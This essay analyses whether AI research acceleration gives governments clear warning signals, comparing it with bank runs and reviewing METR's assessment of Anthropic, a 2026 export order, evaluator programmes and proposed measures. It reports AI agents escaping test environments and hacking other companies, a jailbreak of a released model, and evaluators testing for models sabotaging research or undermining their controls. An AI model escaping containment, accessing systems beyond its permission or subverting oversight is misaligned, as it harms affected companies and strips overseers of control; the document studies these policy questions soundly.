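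The timing also makes METR's assessment an unlikely cause of the sell-off. Associated Press' *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) first appeared at 1:11 p.m. in New York, and the agency's story about METR, by Chan and Huamani, is stamped 2:24 p.m. Some traders could have read the assessment before the news agencies covered it, so the timing does not rule out an effect.

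An analyst cannot detect a modest effect, in either direction, from one day's share prices. Suppose an AI company's shares typically move by 2% a day for unrelated reasons, and METR's finding moved them by 1%. An analyst would need about 30 similar announcements to have a good chance of detecting that effect, and more if they all came on days as turbulent as this one. The finding was also not a complete surprise, because Anthropic's disclosures in September and on November 2 had pointed the same way. Shares should react only to what investors had not expected.

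An official who looked only at share prices and METR's headline that day could easily have misread the market. They would have seen a crash on the day of the best public evidence of AI acceleration so far, and would probably have been wrong to connect the two.

Anthropic itself had no publicly traded shares that day. Its shares began trading on November 19, after the company had raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). They opened at $111.50, compared with an offer price of $83 (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). Other AI shares fell again on the same day because investors worried that the boom was ending, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026).

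Anthropic told investors nine days before its shares began trading that it had met its threshold for dramatic acceleration. The shares' jump above the offer price does not prove that investors welcomed the news, since a company can set its offer price too low. By contrast, Silicon Valley Bank's shares fell by 60% the day after it disclosed its losses.

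## Would the lack of market signals slow an emergency response?

The argument that it would rests on four premises:

1. Governments rescued banks quickly because the signs of danger were clear.
2. AI acceleration has no such signs.
3. Nothing else would push a government to act as strongly as a bank run or a market crash does.
4. Governments are slow mainly because they fail to recognise a danger, and less because they lack legal powers or a plan.

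If all four are true, a government would probably respond late to a dangerous acceleration even if it had good laws and a detailed plan. But in June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and in September OpenAI stopped training its most capable ones, both without a prior fall in share prices.

### When to start the clock

Silicon Valley Bank is good evidence that clear signals make rescues fast. Its supervisors spent months on each step before the run, but once it began, officials needed only three days to guarantee every deposit. The run ended doubt about the facts, let officials count on each other's support, set a deadline and made waiting the riskier choice. A clear signal isn't always enough. In 1933, President Hoover knew that gold and cash were leaving the banks but did not close them.

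The response to Silicon Valley Bank also looks fast only when measured from the run. In November 2021, sixteen months before the guarantee, supervisors had found basic weaknesses in the bank's planning for a cash shortage. By that standard, the thirteen months between Anthropic's speed-up and METR's estimate of it are not unusually long.

Financial authorities acted late but then quickly. That works tolerably well for banks because a guarantee can undo much of the damage. A company that gets all its money back on Monday has lost very little. An AI emergency might be much harder to reverse, for example if someone has copied a dangerous model or the model has escaped its operator's control. That possibility is a better reason to worry about missing signals than the speed of past rescues.

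### The missing fire alarm

In 1968, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire and then let smoke into the room. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported it. If three students in a room had each decided independently, at least one should have reported the smoke in

1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98%

of the groups. In fact somebody did so in only 38% of them. When a student sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, the figure was 10%.

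Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used this experiment in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. Isegoria's blog post *What's a fire alarm for?* quotes the essay's main idea that an alarm is a less reliable sign of a fire than smoke under a door. People leave anyway because everyone has heard the alarm and nobody will look foolish for reacting to it.

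Yudkowsky argued that no event would play this role for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, so people would have to act without an alarm. He argued that those who waited for one would not act "until it’s too late to help much, in the best case" (quoted in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter*, 2017). The explainer *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists milestones that people once proposed as signs of imminent AGI, such as winning at chess and Go or creating art. AI systems passed them, but people never widely agreed that any of them meant AGI was close.

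METR's assessment is better evidence of accelerating AI progress than most fire alarms are of fire. But people know to leave the building when a fire alarm sounds, while officials have not agreed what they should do when the pace of progress doubles.

Toner and colleagues report that experts disagree partly because they make different assumptions about how AI research works, so new data may not settle the dispute. Suppose an AI company's code output doubles again. An expert who believes in a feedback loop will think it has started, while one who believes experiments are the bottleneck will see more code waiting for the same number of chips. The workshop report concludes that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

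The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes a related problem for governments as the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities advance faster than evidence about their risks accumulates. A government that acts early may choose measures that do not work, while one that waits may leave people unprotected. According to a summary by the law firm Wiggin, the report describes it as plausible that progress will slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically by 2030. It is hard to justify an emergency order with a forecast this broad, even if it honestly reflects the uncertainty.

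However, people can prepare for an emergency without agreeing that one has begun. The experts at the 2025 workshop disagreed widely about how likely an intelligence explosion was, but they broadly agreed that it was possible and that preparation should start immediately. Larger accelerations may also be easier to detect. A doubling can take several model releases to confirm, while a fivefold speed-up might be obvious from the first release. So the claim that AI acceleration has no clear signals is roughly right for the speed-up METR measured, but it may not hold for a much larger one.

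### The order of June 12, 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, it received a letter from the US government ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals worldwide, including its own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut off both models for all its customers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter.

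The evidence seems to have been thin. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards on Fable 5, but the government had described its evidence only verbally. The technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration that Anthropic reviewed, Fable 5 found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which Anthropic wrote that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

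Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, and officials may have known more than they told the company. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30, after 18 days, and access returned on July 1. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the department had reviewed the national security concerns and that Anthropic had worked with the government. The reversal alone does not show whether officials concluded that the jailbreak was minor or Anthropic fixed what worried them.

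Either way, the order shows that a government can act within days without a fall in share prices to prompt it. Officials withdrew the product three days after its release, when, by Anthropic's account, hundreds of millions of people could use it.

But the trigger for the order was something a model could do, which an official could watch in a demonstration. Nobody can demonstrate a doubling of research speed in the same way. The order would also have done little to slow acceleration inside the company. As Anthropic described it, the order did not stop American employees from using the models for research, and it did not mention training new models.

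### OpenAI's training pauses

By August 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their test environments and hacked other companies. One target of OpenAI's agents was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 51 House Democrats called for hearings and signed letters asking the two companies for an explanation.

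On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error. It also improved its security, but *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that its agents escaped from a supposedly secure environment again on the weekend of September 19 and 20. OpenAI paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company announced this restriction on October 23.

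An escape is about as close as AI has come to a signal like a bank run. The victim has a record of the break-in, so the AI company can't easily deny it, and the break-in is itself part of the harm. OpenAI's second pause began the same weekend as the escape.

OpenAI was stopping its own training in response to the incident, though, and government officials reacted more slowly in public. On September 28, two senators were still asking why the administration had not announced a federal investigation of the companies involved. Officials may have been investigating in secret, but there was still no visible emergency response from the government.

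Escapes are also a poor guide to the pace of research. OpenAI would have had the same reasons to pause if its research had been moving at its 2024 speed, and a company with excellent security could speed up its research greatly without any incident. When an incident happens, people may not realise at first that AI caused it. A Time magazine article, quoted above the republished column *AI and Systemic Risk* by Cecchetti and Lumsdaine, warns that an AI emergency might first look like an ordinary outage or security failure.

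### Warnings from insiders and intelligence agencies

Employees of AI companies see the evidence first, so they could in principle raise the alarm long before an auditor publishes anything. In September 2026, Anthropic insiders warned that AI could end humanity, and *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) describes the alarm among lawmakers that followed. One House Democrat said, "We should absolutely act, and act with urgency." On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down.

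Mowshowitz wondered why METR's findings surprised so many people in November, since those with access to the companies' secrets had already been "shouting from the rooftops". If many people with inside information sound alarmed, outsiders should take that as evidence even if they can't examine the information.

But insiders' warnings are easy to dispute. On October 5, the Republican senator Bernie Moreno accused Amodei of alarmism and saw a contradiction between warning of human extinction and preparing to sell shares to the public. *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策*, an article by 李 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the exchange. A bank's chief executive would probably start a run by warning the public that the bank might soon collapse, whereas investors bought a record amount of Anthropic's shares two months after Amodei warned the public about AI.

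Intelligence agencies could also learn of an acceleration without waiting for prices to move. They may be a government's only practical way to learn about research at foreign companies that don't allow outside auditors. But officials who act on secret intelligence may be unable to show their evidence, so other people have to trust them. The order of June 12 had this weakness, because Anthropic received no specific evidence in writing and disputed what it was told.

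Incidents, demonstrations and warnings can therefore replace market signals in some emergencies. They are less likely to do so when research speeds up quietly, nothing goes wrong in public and officials have reasons to doubt the people warning them.

### Recognising the danger or being able to act

Officials convinced they face an emergency often find a legal power to deal with it. Roosevelt closed the banks under a 1917 wartime law, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to withdraw a commercial AI model. These cases support the view that recognising the danger is the hard part.

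But the US government seems to have recognised some of the danger in May 2026 and then decided not to give itself more power. According to an October letter from Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal to administration officials, as summarised by 李, a draft from the national cyber director's office would have required a 60-day government evaluation of frontier models, followed by 75 days of testing with a limited group of users. The draft would also have let the government block any model that posed an unacceptable risk.

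Citing press reports, the senators wrote that executives from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected, and that the administration then narrowed the scheme and made it voluntary. It later cut the testing window from 90 days to 30, reportedly after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI raised concerns with President Trump. The senators are political opponents of the administration, so their account of its motives deserves some caution. Still, even without a market crash, the officials who wrote the May draft saw why a government might want to block a dangerous model.

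In its June 12 statement, Anthropic supported giving the government the power to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law. It could still object to a particular draft while supporting such a power in general.

In September, President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown. A better measure of research speed might not have changed his decision, because he argued that the United States had to win the AI race. People who care most about winning that race could treat evidence of faster progress as good news.

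If an official had a perfect meter on November 5 showing that Anthropic was progressing twice as fast as before, she would no longer have to argue about redactions or benchmarks. But she would still have to decide whether a doubling was dangerous, find a law that let her act and work out what to order. Officials had much less to decide once Silicon Valley Bank's cash balance was negative.

The claim that recognition matters more than authority and planning is therefore hard to defend. For a moderate acceleration in 2026, disagreement about what the evidence implied and a lack of power over internal research seem to have mattered at least as much as recognition. The Time article adds a planning problem, since it is unclear who would declare an AI incident an international emergency.

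Market signals can also help officials get the authority to act. Falling share prices probably helped officials win new powers from Congress in 2008, and deposit outflows helped the Federal Reserve meet a legal test in 2023. Without events like these, officials may have a harder time winning the powers they need, even if they privately believe the warnings. Governments can avoid part of this delay by passing laws and rehearsing decisions before the evidence is clear.

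### The month after METR's assessment

The clearest official reaction to METR's November 5 assessment came from the British Parliament rather than a government. On November 27, the chair of the House of Commons committee that covers business and science asked Anthropic for the unredacted report.

In the letter *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on December 4. White called METR's findings serious but repeated Anthropic's reason for the redactions, that the missing material could help its competitors. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day in a letter with the same title. Byrne pointed out that commercial secrecy was a reason not to publish the material but did not prevent Anthropic from sharing it with the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by December 11.

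The committee took 22 days to ask for the evidence, and a week later it still did not have it. Nobody should expect parliamentary scrutiny to move as fast as a bank rescue, but the delay shows how far officials can be from making an emergency decision if they first have to ask a company for the facts.

The most visible U.S. step came on December 3, when the White House's AI task force and six companies set deadlines for four goals of an accord they had already signed, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). By December 31, each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reports further January deadlines for control standards and board reviews.

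The work behind this began too early to be a response to METR. The companies and President Trump signed the accord on September 29. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised it that day as an example of working with companies instead of regulating them. Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter in mid-October.

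METR's findings might have influenced the choice of dates, since the accord had none before December. But there is no direct evidence of that, and hiring auditors would have been a natural next step anyway. The accord also has no penalties for companies that miss a deadline (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

Proposals for emergency shutdown powers in California and Congress also date from November. Their timing alone does not show that METR prompted them, because lawmakers had been worried about escaped agents since the summer.

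A lack of emergency action after November 5 does not prove that governments missed an emergency. METR had agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. An official who read and believed the whole assessment could reasonably have decided that it called for better monitoring rather than an order to halt training.

### How often a weak alarm would be wrong

A government that worries about acting late may act too readily instead. Suppose it tests AI companies for dangerous acceleration every quarter, and the test detects 80% of real emergencies but also gives a false alarm in 5% of the quarters without one.

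Whether officials should believe an alarm depends on how common real emergencies are. The table shows what would happen in 1,000 quarterly checks.

| Real emergencies | Detected | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 50 | 7% |
| 20 | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| 100 | 80 | 45 | 64% |

With 20 real emergencies, three out of four alarms are false, even though the test is right about 95% of the time. In the test economists used for bank runs, fewer than 0.2% of ordinary days crossed the threshold. If the government's test had that false alarm rate, 89% of its alarms would be real.

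The number of real emergencies in the first column is also what experts disagree about most. Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is likely will believe an alarm that someone who thinks it nearly impossible will dismiss, and both could be reasoning correctly from their own assumptions.

A second test can help if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. In the middle row, a second positive result from an equally good test would raise the chance of a real emergency from 25% to 84%. But most measures of AI acceleration rely on the same companies' models and data. For example, if a benchmark exaggerates progress, several indexes that include it may be wrong at the same time.

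Even a 25% chance can justify action. Let *A* be the harm from acting when there is no emergency, and *W* the harm from failing to act when there is one. With 49 false alarms for every 16 real ones, acting does less harm on average if

16 × *W* > 49 × *A*

so *W* has to be a little more than three times *A*. Officials can meet this condition more easily by choosing a measure that does little harm if they turn out to be wrong. A short halt to one training run might qualify. OpenAI paused training twice in less than two months and still released new models in November, so a pause of a week or two seems to be something a large AI company can survive.

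Withdrawing a popular product does more harm, because customers may depend on it. The calculation also leaves out the harm from repeated mistakes. If a government imposes emergency orders and lifts them a few weeks later without a convincing explanation, companies and courts will be more sceptical of the next one. Officials may also become more reluctant to issue one, even when the danger is real.

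Central banks have an easier problem because if they lend against good collateral to a bank that turns out not to need the money, the bank usually pays it back with interest.

### What a year's delay costs

Chan and Huamani quote METR's finding that Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before October 2025. At that pace, as much progress happens during a three-month delay as used to happen in six months. The federal task force has 120 days to make recommendations, which would be equivalent to about eight months of progress at the old rate.

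The cost would rise further if progress kept accelerating. Suppose the pace is now twice the old rate and doubles again over each following year. After a delay of *t* years, the amount of progress, in years at the old rate, would be

2 × (2ᵗ − 1) / ln 2

| Delay | If the pace stays doubled | If it doubles again each year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | 6.6 months |
| 6 months | 12 months | 14 months |
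| 12 months | 24 months | 35 months |

Which column is right hardly matters for a delay of a few months, but for a delay of a year the difference is 11 months of progress at the old rate. METR found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of computing power or data, holding back Anthropic's progress. It also judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although the company's researchers described "signs of life". Further acceleration is therefore plausible, but the yearly doubling in the table is only an illustration.

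Benchmark progress doesn't measure danger. Two years' worth of improvement in coding might make a model much more useful but only slightly more dangerous, while a small improvement in its ability to attack computer systems could make it much more dangerous. Waiting also has some value if officials use the time to collect better evidence. The delay is most harmful when a government needs a fixed number of months to respond, because if progress doubles in speed, a rule based on a six-month-old model will be as outdated as one based on a year-old model was before.

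Faster progress also makes false alarms more harmful. An unnecessary two-week halt now delays about as much improvement as used to take four weeks, including improvements that could help doctors or scientists. Faster progress therefore strengthens the case for acting on weak evidence only if it raises the harm from a missed emergency by more than it raises the harm from a needless halt.

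## Signals that could be built for AI acceleration

Better evidence would make officials less likely to respond late or to halt a training run unnecessarily. Proposals for supplying it range from standard statistics on AI research to laws that would force a decision once a measure crossed a set threshold. None would produce a signal as clear as a bank running out of cash. But no single measure needs all five properties of a good signal if others make up for what it lacks.

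### Fourteen measures of automated research

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, proposed 14 measures in four groups, most of which AI companies would collect themselves.

| Group | Measures |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's performance on research tasks; the same tasks done by people, AI and mixed teams; whether oversight catches an AI told to sabotage research; tests for misaligned behavior; computing power needed to reach a given score |
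| Surveys | Staff views on how much AI helps; AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
| Operations | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-produced work; incidents in which AI tried to subvert research |
| Organization | Number of researchers and spread of their performance; how the company divides its computing power; computing power as a share of research spending; what AI may do without human approval |

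Ten of these are about how much of the research AI does. The other four are about oversight, meaning how well people understand and control the research.

The computing power needed for a given score is the most direct measure of progress. If a company needed 100 units last year to reach a benchmark score and needs 50 now, its efficiency has doubled. A company could publish a rough figure with every new model, but a careful one may require training extra models for comparison, so quarterly reports are more realistic. The measure does not identify the cause of an improvement. The paper cites a comparison in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. A company that only trains bigger models can therefore appear to have found better methods. It could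 also exaggerate or hide its progress by choosing which benchmarks to report.

Software could record how researchers spend their time by classifying what is on their screens. A shift from writing code to instructing AI and checking its output would be strong evidence of automation, and a company could report the results every week. If Anthropic had kept such records before AI tools arrived, Kwa of METR would not have had to assume that Anthropic's researchers spent half their time coding. But the software would miss thinking done away from the screen, and employees may object to the surveillance. A company could also define the categories to suit itself, for example by counting time spent checking AI-written code as ordinary programming.

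Computing power as a share of research spending is the easiest of the three to collect, because accountants already have the numbers. Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on researchers and raises its spending on computing for research from $3 billion to $9 billion the next year, so that the share rises from 75% to 90%. The increase could come from putting thousands of AI agents to work or from one much larger training run. Chan and colleagues suggest reading the share together with a breakdown of what the computing power was used for. Audited accounts would make the total fairly hard to fake, but they come out months after the spending.

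All these measures can miss the most important change. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, and AI takes over 90 of them and finishes that work almost instantly. The project now takes 10 hours, a tenfold speedup. If AI then takes over 5 more hours, the automated share rises only from 90% to 95%, but the speed doubles to twenty times the original. The paper warns of this problem and adds that many of its measures are lagging indicators, which show automation only after it has happened.

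It also warns that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention. A company selling shares may be tempted to overstate it, so that investors believe its research is speeding up. Outside organizations could collect some of the data themselves to reduce both risks.

The paper recommends reporting the most sensitive measures to governments confidentially, possibly as industry-wide totals. Totals would protect trade secrets, but they could hide the changes officials most need to know about. If one company's research doubled in speed while its competitors slowed, the total might hardly move, just as the weekly figures for the banking system did not show deposits moving from one bank to another.

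### Epoch AI's list of research tasks

When a company reports that AI does "most coding", it leaves out how much of the rest of the job people still do. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) tries to describe the whole job. O\*NET is a database of the tasks in about 1,000 American occupations, and economists use it to study automation. Its entries for computer scientists are too vague for this purpose, so Epoch AI wrote its own list of more than sixty tasks in six categories. One group of tasks, for example, covers monitoring training runs and catching and fixing problems as they appear.

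Epoch AI rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the work with little or no human involvement. At 3, AI does large parts of the task under close direction, and at 4 it does most of it while a person supervises.

A panel could keep the list timely by updating the ratings every month. The ratings are easy to dispute, though, and Epoch AI calls them quite subjective. An average would also be misleading. If AI scored 5 on 57 of 60 tasks and 2 on the other three, the average would be 4.85, but those three tasks might still delay everything else. Officials would learn more from the lowest ratings than from the average.

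The list could also go out of date in a way that makes AI look less capable than it is. Epoch AI's example is writing a memo to summarize findings, which AI systems may not need to do if they can share results with each other another way. A memo task that stayed at 2 would then not prevent full automation.

The list is most useful for giving companies a common vocabulary. If two companies published their ratings with evidence for each task, outsiders could see whether the companies disagreed about AI's abilities or were describing different work.

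### Evaluators inside AI companies

In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). In October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR such access. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six evaluators are involved and that the company cannot veto their findings.

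People inside a company can notice a problem as it develops. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the trouble began much earlier in development. Such tests would also miss a speedup in research, which can happen long before a company releases anything.

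Regular reports would help even without permanent staff. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), Helen Toner, who co-wrote *When AI Builds AI*, suggests assessing each company's most capable models on a fixed schedule, such as every quarter. METR designed its spring report on four companies to be repeated on a regular schedule, whether or not the companies had released new models.

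By a rough calculation, reporting on a fixed schedule could let the public learn of a speed-up sooner. In the earlier example of a company that finishes a model every two months, an analyst typically needed six months to detect a doubling of the pace. With quarterly reports, the finding would wait another month and a half on average for the next one. If writing the report took a month, the public would know after eight and a half months, compared with thirteen for Anthropic's actual speed-up.

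The comparison with bank examiners is weaker when it comes to powers.

| | Examiners at a large US bank | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | The government | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| What they can see | Whatever they need from the bank's books | Much of what employees see, but Anthropic can refuse requests | Material within an agreed scope |
| What they can order | Limits on growth, an end to a line of business, new managers | Nothing | Nothing |
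| Who learns the findings | The bank and its regulators | The public, after redactions | Mostly the public, after redactions |

Julie Andersen Hill, a banking-law scholar and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, questions what evaluators are for if they cannot make a company do anything, according to a report by 杨 on the Chinese news site iFeng, which cites CNBC. Hill thinks evaluators resemble an internal compliance department if the company picks them, decides what they see and can ignore their conclusions.

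That is a strong objection to treating evaluators as regulators, but it matters less if their job is to supply a signal. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had all the powers in the table but never ordered the bank to change its securities holdings. Hill also acknowledges that examiners have failed to prevent major bank failures and that critics often accuse them of being too close to the banks.

For a reliable signal, it matters more that a bank cannot withhold anything from its examiners or ask them to leave. Gyges argues that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it. He also questions METR's independence, quoting its disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess, but that rule does not address friendships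 or METR's need to be invited back.

A law could fix part of this by guaranteeing evaluators access and requiring them to tell a government agency, in confidence, what the company has removed from the public version of their report. It would not need to give them the power to halt a training run. Evaluators already have one advantage over bank examiners because they publish their reports, which gives legislators, investors and other governments the same information on the same day.

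OpenAI's program is narrower. On September 12, its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's commitment. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four organizations:

- Apollo Research has six people there for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they are investigating whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or the controls on them.
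- Transluce has six weeks to review the company's tests for behavior such as deception, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains.
- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and expects to test the company's monitoring again.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

All four assignments are worth doing, but none of them is to measure how fast OpenAI's research is moving, so an assessor could do them well and still have nothing to report about acceleration.

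The terms also limit what assessors can learn by accident. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, points out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a further condition that bars Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may, however, reveal that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

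OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such programs exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the program but thinks it falls well short of Altman's pledge. That seems right, since assessors have to ask before speaking to other staff, which few employees have to do.

### Reporting computing use as it happens

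Economists found the bank runs of March 2023 in the Federal Reserve's payment records. The closest equivalent for AI research would be a record of how each company uses its chips. Chan and colleagues propose measuring how much computing power goes to each stage of training, to evaluation, to experiments, to AI agents that work inside the company, and to serving customers. If the internal agents' share grew much faster than the customers' share, AI would probably be taking over more of the research.

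Companies already track computing use closely to control costs and plan training runs, which can require reservations months ahead. Software could label each job automatically. An agency could then receive the figures daily, which would make this the timeliest of the proposed measures.

But the test that found bank runs would not work here without changes, because automation can grow slowly. Suppose internal agents use 10% of a company's computing power, and the daily figure varies with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. A jump to 16% overnight would be six standard deviations and would set off an alarm. Now suppose the share rises steadily by half a point a month. Today's figure is then always about 3 points above the average of the past year. The steady rise also makes the past year's figures more spread out, with a standard deviation of about 2 points. The test statistic is therefore

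z = 3 / 2 = 1.5

and it stays there however long the rise continues. The alarm, set at 5, would never go off. If the agency compared each day with a fixed starting year instead, the same rise would cross the line after ten months.

Computing records are also easier to manipulate than payment records. Both banks record a transfer between them, so neither can easily invent one. When a company rents chips, the cloud provider can confirm how many it used, but usually not whether it used them to run experiments or serve customers. A company could label a research agent as a product test. Even accurate records can mislead, because a more efficient agent does the same research with less computing power.

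Unlike a withdrawal from a bank, a rise in computing use harms nobody by itself. An agency could use it to decide which company to question. A 20% fall in a bank's share price was roughly as useful in March 2023, but the agency would not have to make the computing data public. Companies regard these figures as highly sensitive, and in 2024 many stopped disclosing even the computing power used for early training, so regular reporting would probably require a law.

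### A limit based on predicting text

On November 30, 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring ability by perplexity.

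Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each point, gives a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. If it gave the words that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

If a model assigns three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity.

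This is attractive as a signal because a company can calculate it within hours, even during training, and it doesn't hit a ceiling as quickly as a benchmark that models learn to answer perfectly. OpenAI has released figures for its models over time, which Mowshowitz called an excellent sign.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Limiting perplexity would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

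Kaplan's last point is the most serious, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at writing software or running experiments without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Reasoning models, which Epoch AI identified as the apparent cause of an earlier acceleration, get much of their skill from this kind of training. A company that had reached the perplexity limit could therefore keep improving its models in the way that matters most for automated research.

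Companies normally have an incentive to cheat so that their models score better on tests, but a company close to a limit would have an incentive to make its model score worse. It could leave certain kinds of text out of training or report the score of a weakened version of the model. Even if companies are honest, their figures are comparable only if they use the same passages and adjust for how their models split words into pieces.

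Perplexity could still be a useful shared statistic alongside others, especially now that two competitors have published it. It would be a poor limit on its own because it has no fixed relationship to harm.

### Rules that force officials to act

AI acceleration has no natural deadline, but a law could create one and settle in advance who decides and which measurement counts. Prompt corrective action, a 1991 rule that makes US regulators step in when a bank's capital falls too low, works this way. An undercapitalized bank must submit a plan to rebuild its capital, normally within 45 days, and cannot grow freely in the meantime. If its tangible equity, roughly what its shareholders would have left without counting assets such as goodwill, falls to 2% of its assets or less, regulators normally have to put it into receivership or conservatorship within 90 days.

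Such a rule changes how officials weigh the risk of being wrong. A regulator who closes a bank that might have survived gets less blame if the law required the closure, and a regulator who does nothing has to explain why.

The weakness is that official capital can leave out losses on bonds, as it did at Silicon Valley Bank. Suppose a bank has $100 million in assets on its books and $92 million in deposits, so its capital is 8% of its assets. If its bonds then lose $7 million in market value but it plans to keep them, its official capital is still 8%. If it had to sell everything today, it would get $93 million and have $1 million left after repaying depositors. That is about 1.1% of its assets, well within the lowest capital category. In 2011, the Government Accountability Office found that failed banks that had gone through prompt corrective action cost the insurance fund about as much,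 relative to their assets, as failed banks that had not.

A law for AI could copy the graduated steps, but it would also face a lag, because it takes several models to confirm a faster trend. The law could require less evidence for milder steps. In the earlier example, the analyst required an estimated speed-up of at least 1.96 standard errors, which gave her a 41% chance of detecting a doubling after four months. Requiring only one standard error would raise that chance to about 77%, but when nothing had changed, she would report a speed-up about 16% of the time instead of 2.5%.

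That would be a bad standard for halting a training run, but a sensible one for requiring monthly reports instead of quarterly ones. A stricter test could determine whether outside evaluators had to check the company's security, and an even stricter one whether training had to stop. Prompt corrective action might have worked better if it had begun with similarly light measures, triggered by an indicator that changed earlier than capital.

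### Why a price can lose its meaning once officials act on it

After the 2008 crisis, the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales proposed replacing slow accounting figures with the price of credit default swaps, which insure against a bank's default. If the price for a large bank rose above a set level, the bank would have to issue new shares until the price came back down. If that did not happen within a fixed time, the regulator would intervene. Traders update these prices every day and would have no reason to ignore losses that accountants ignored. But the trigger would have given no warning in the early summer of 2007, when this insurance was at its cheapest.

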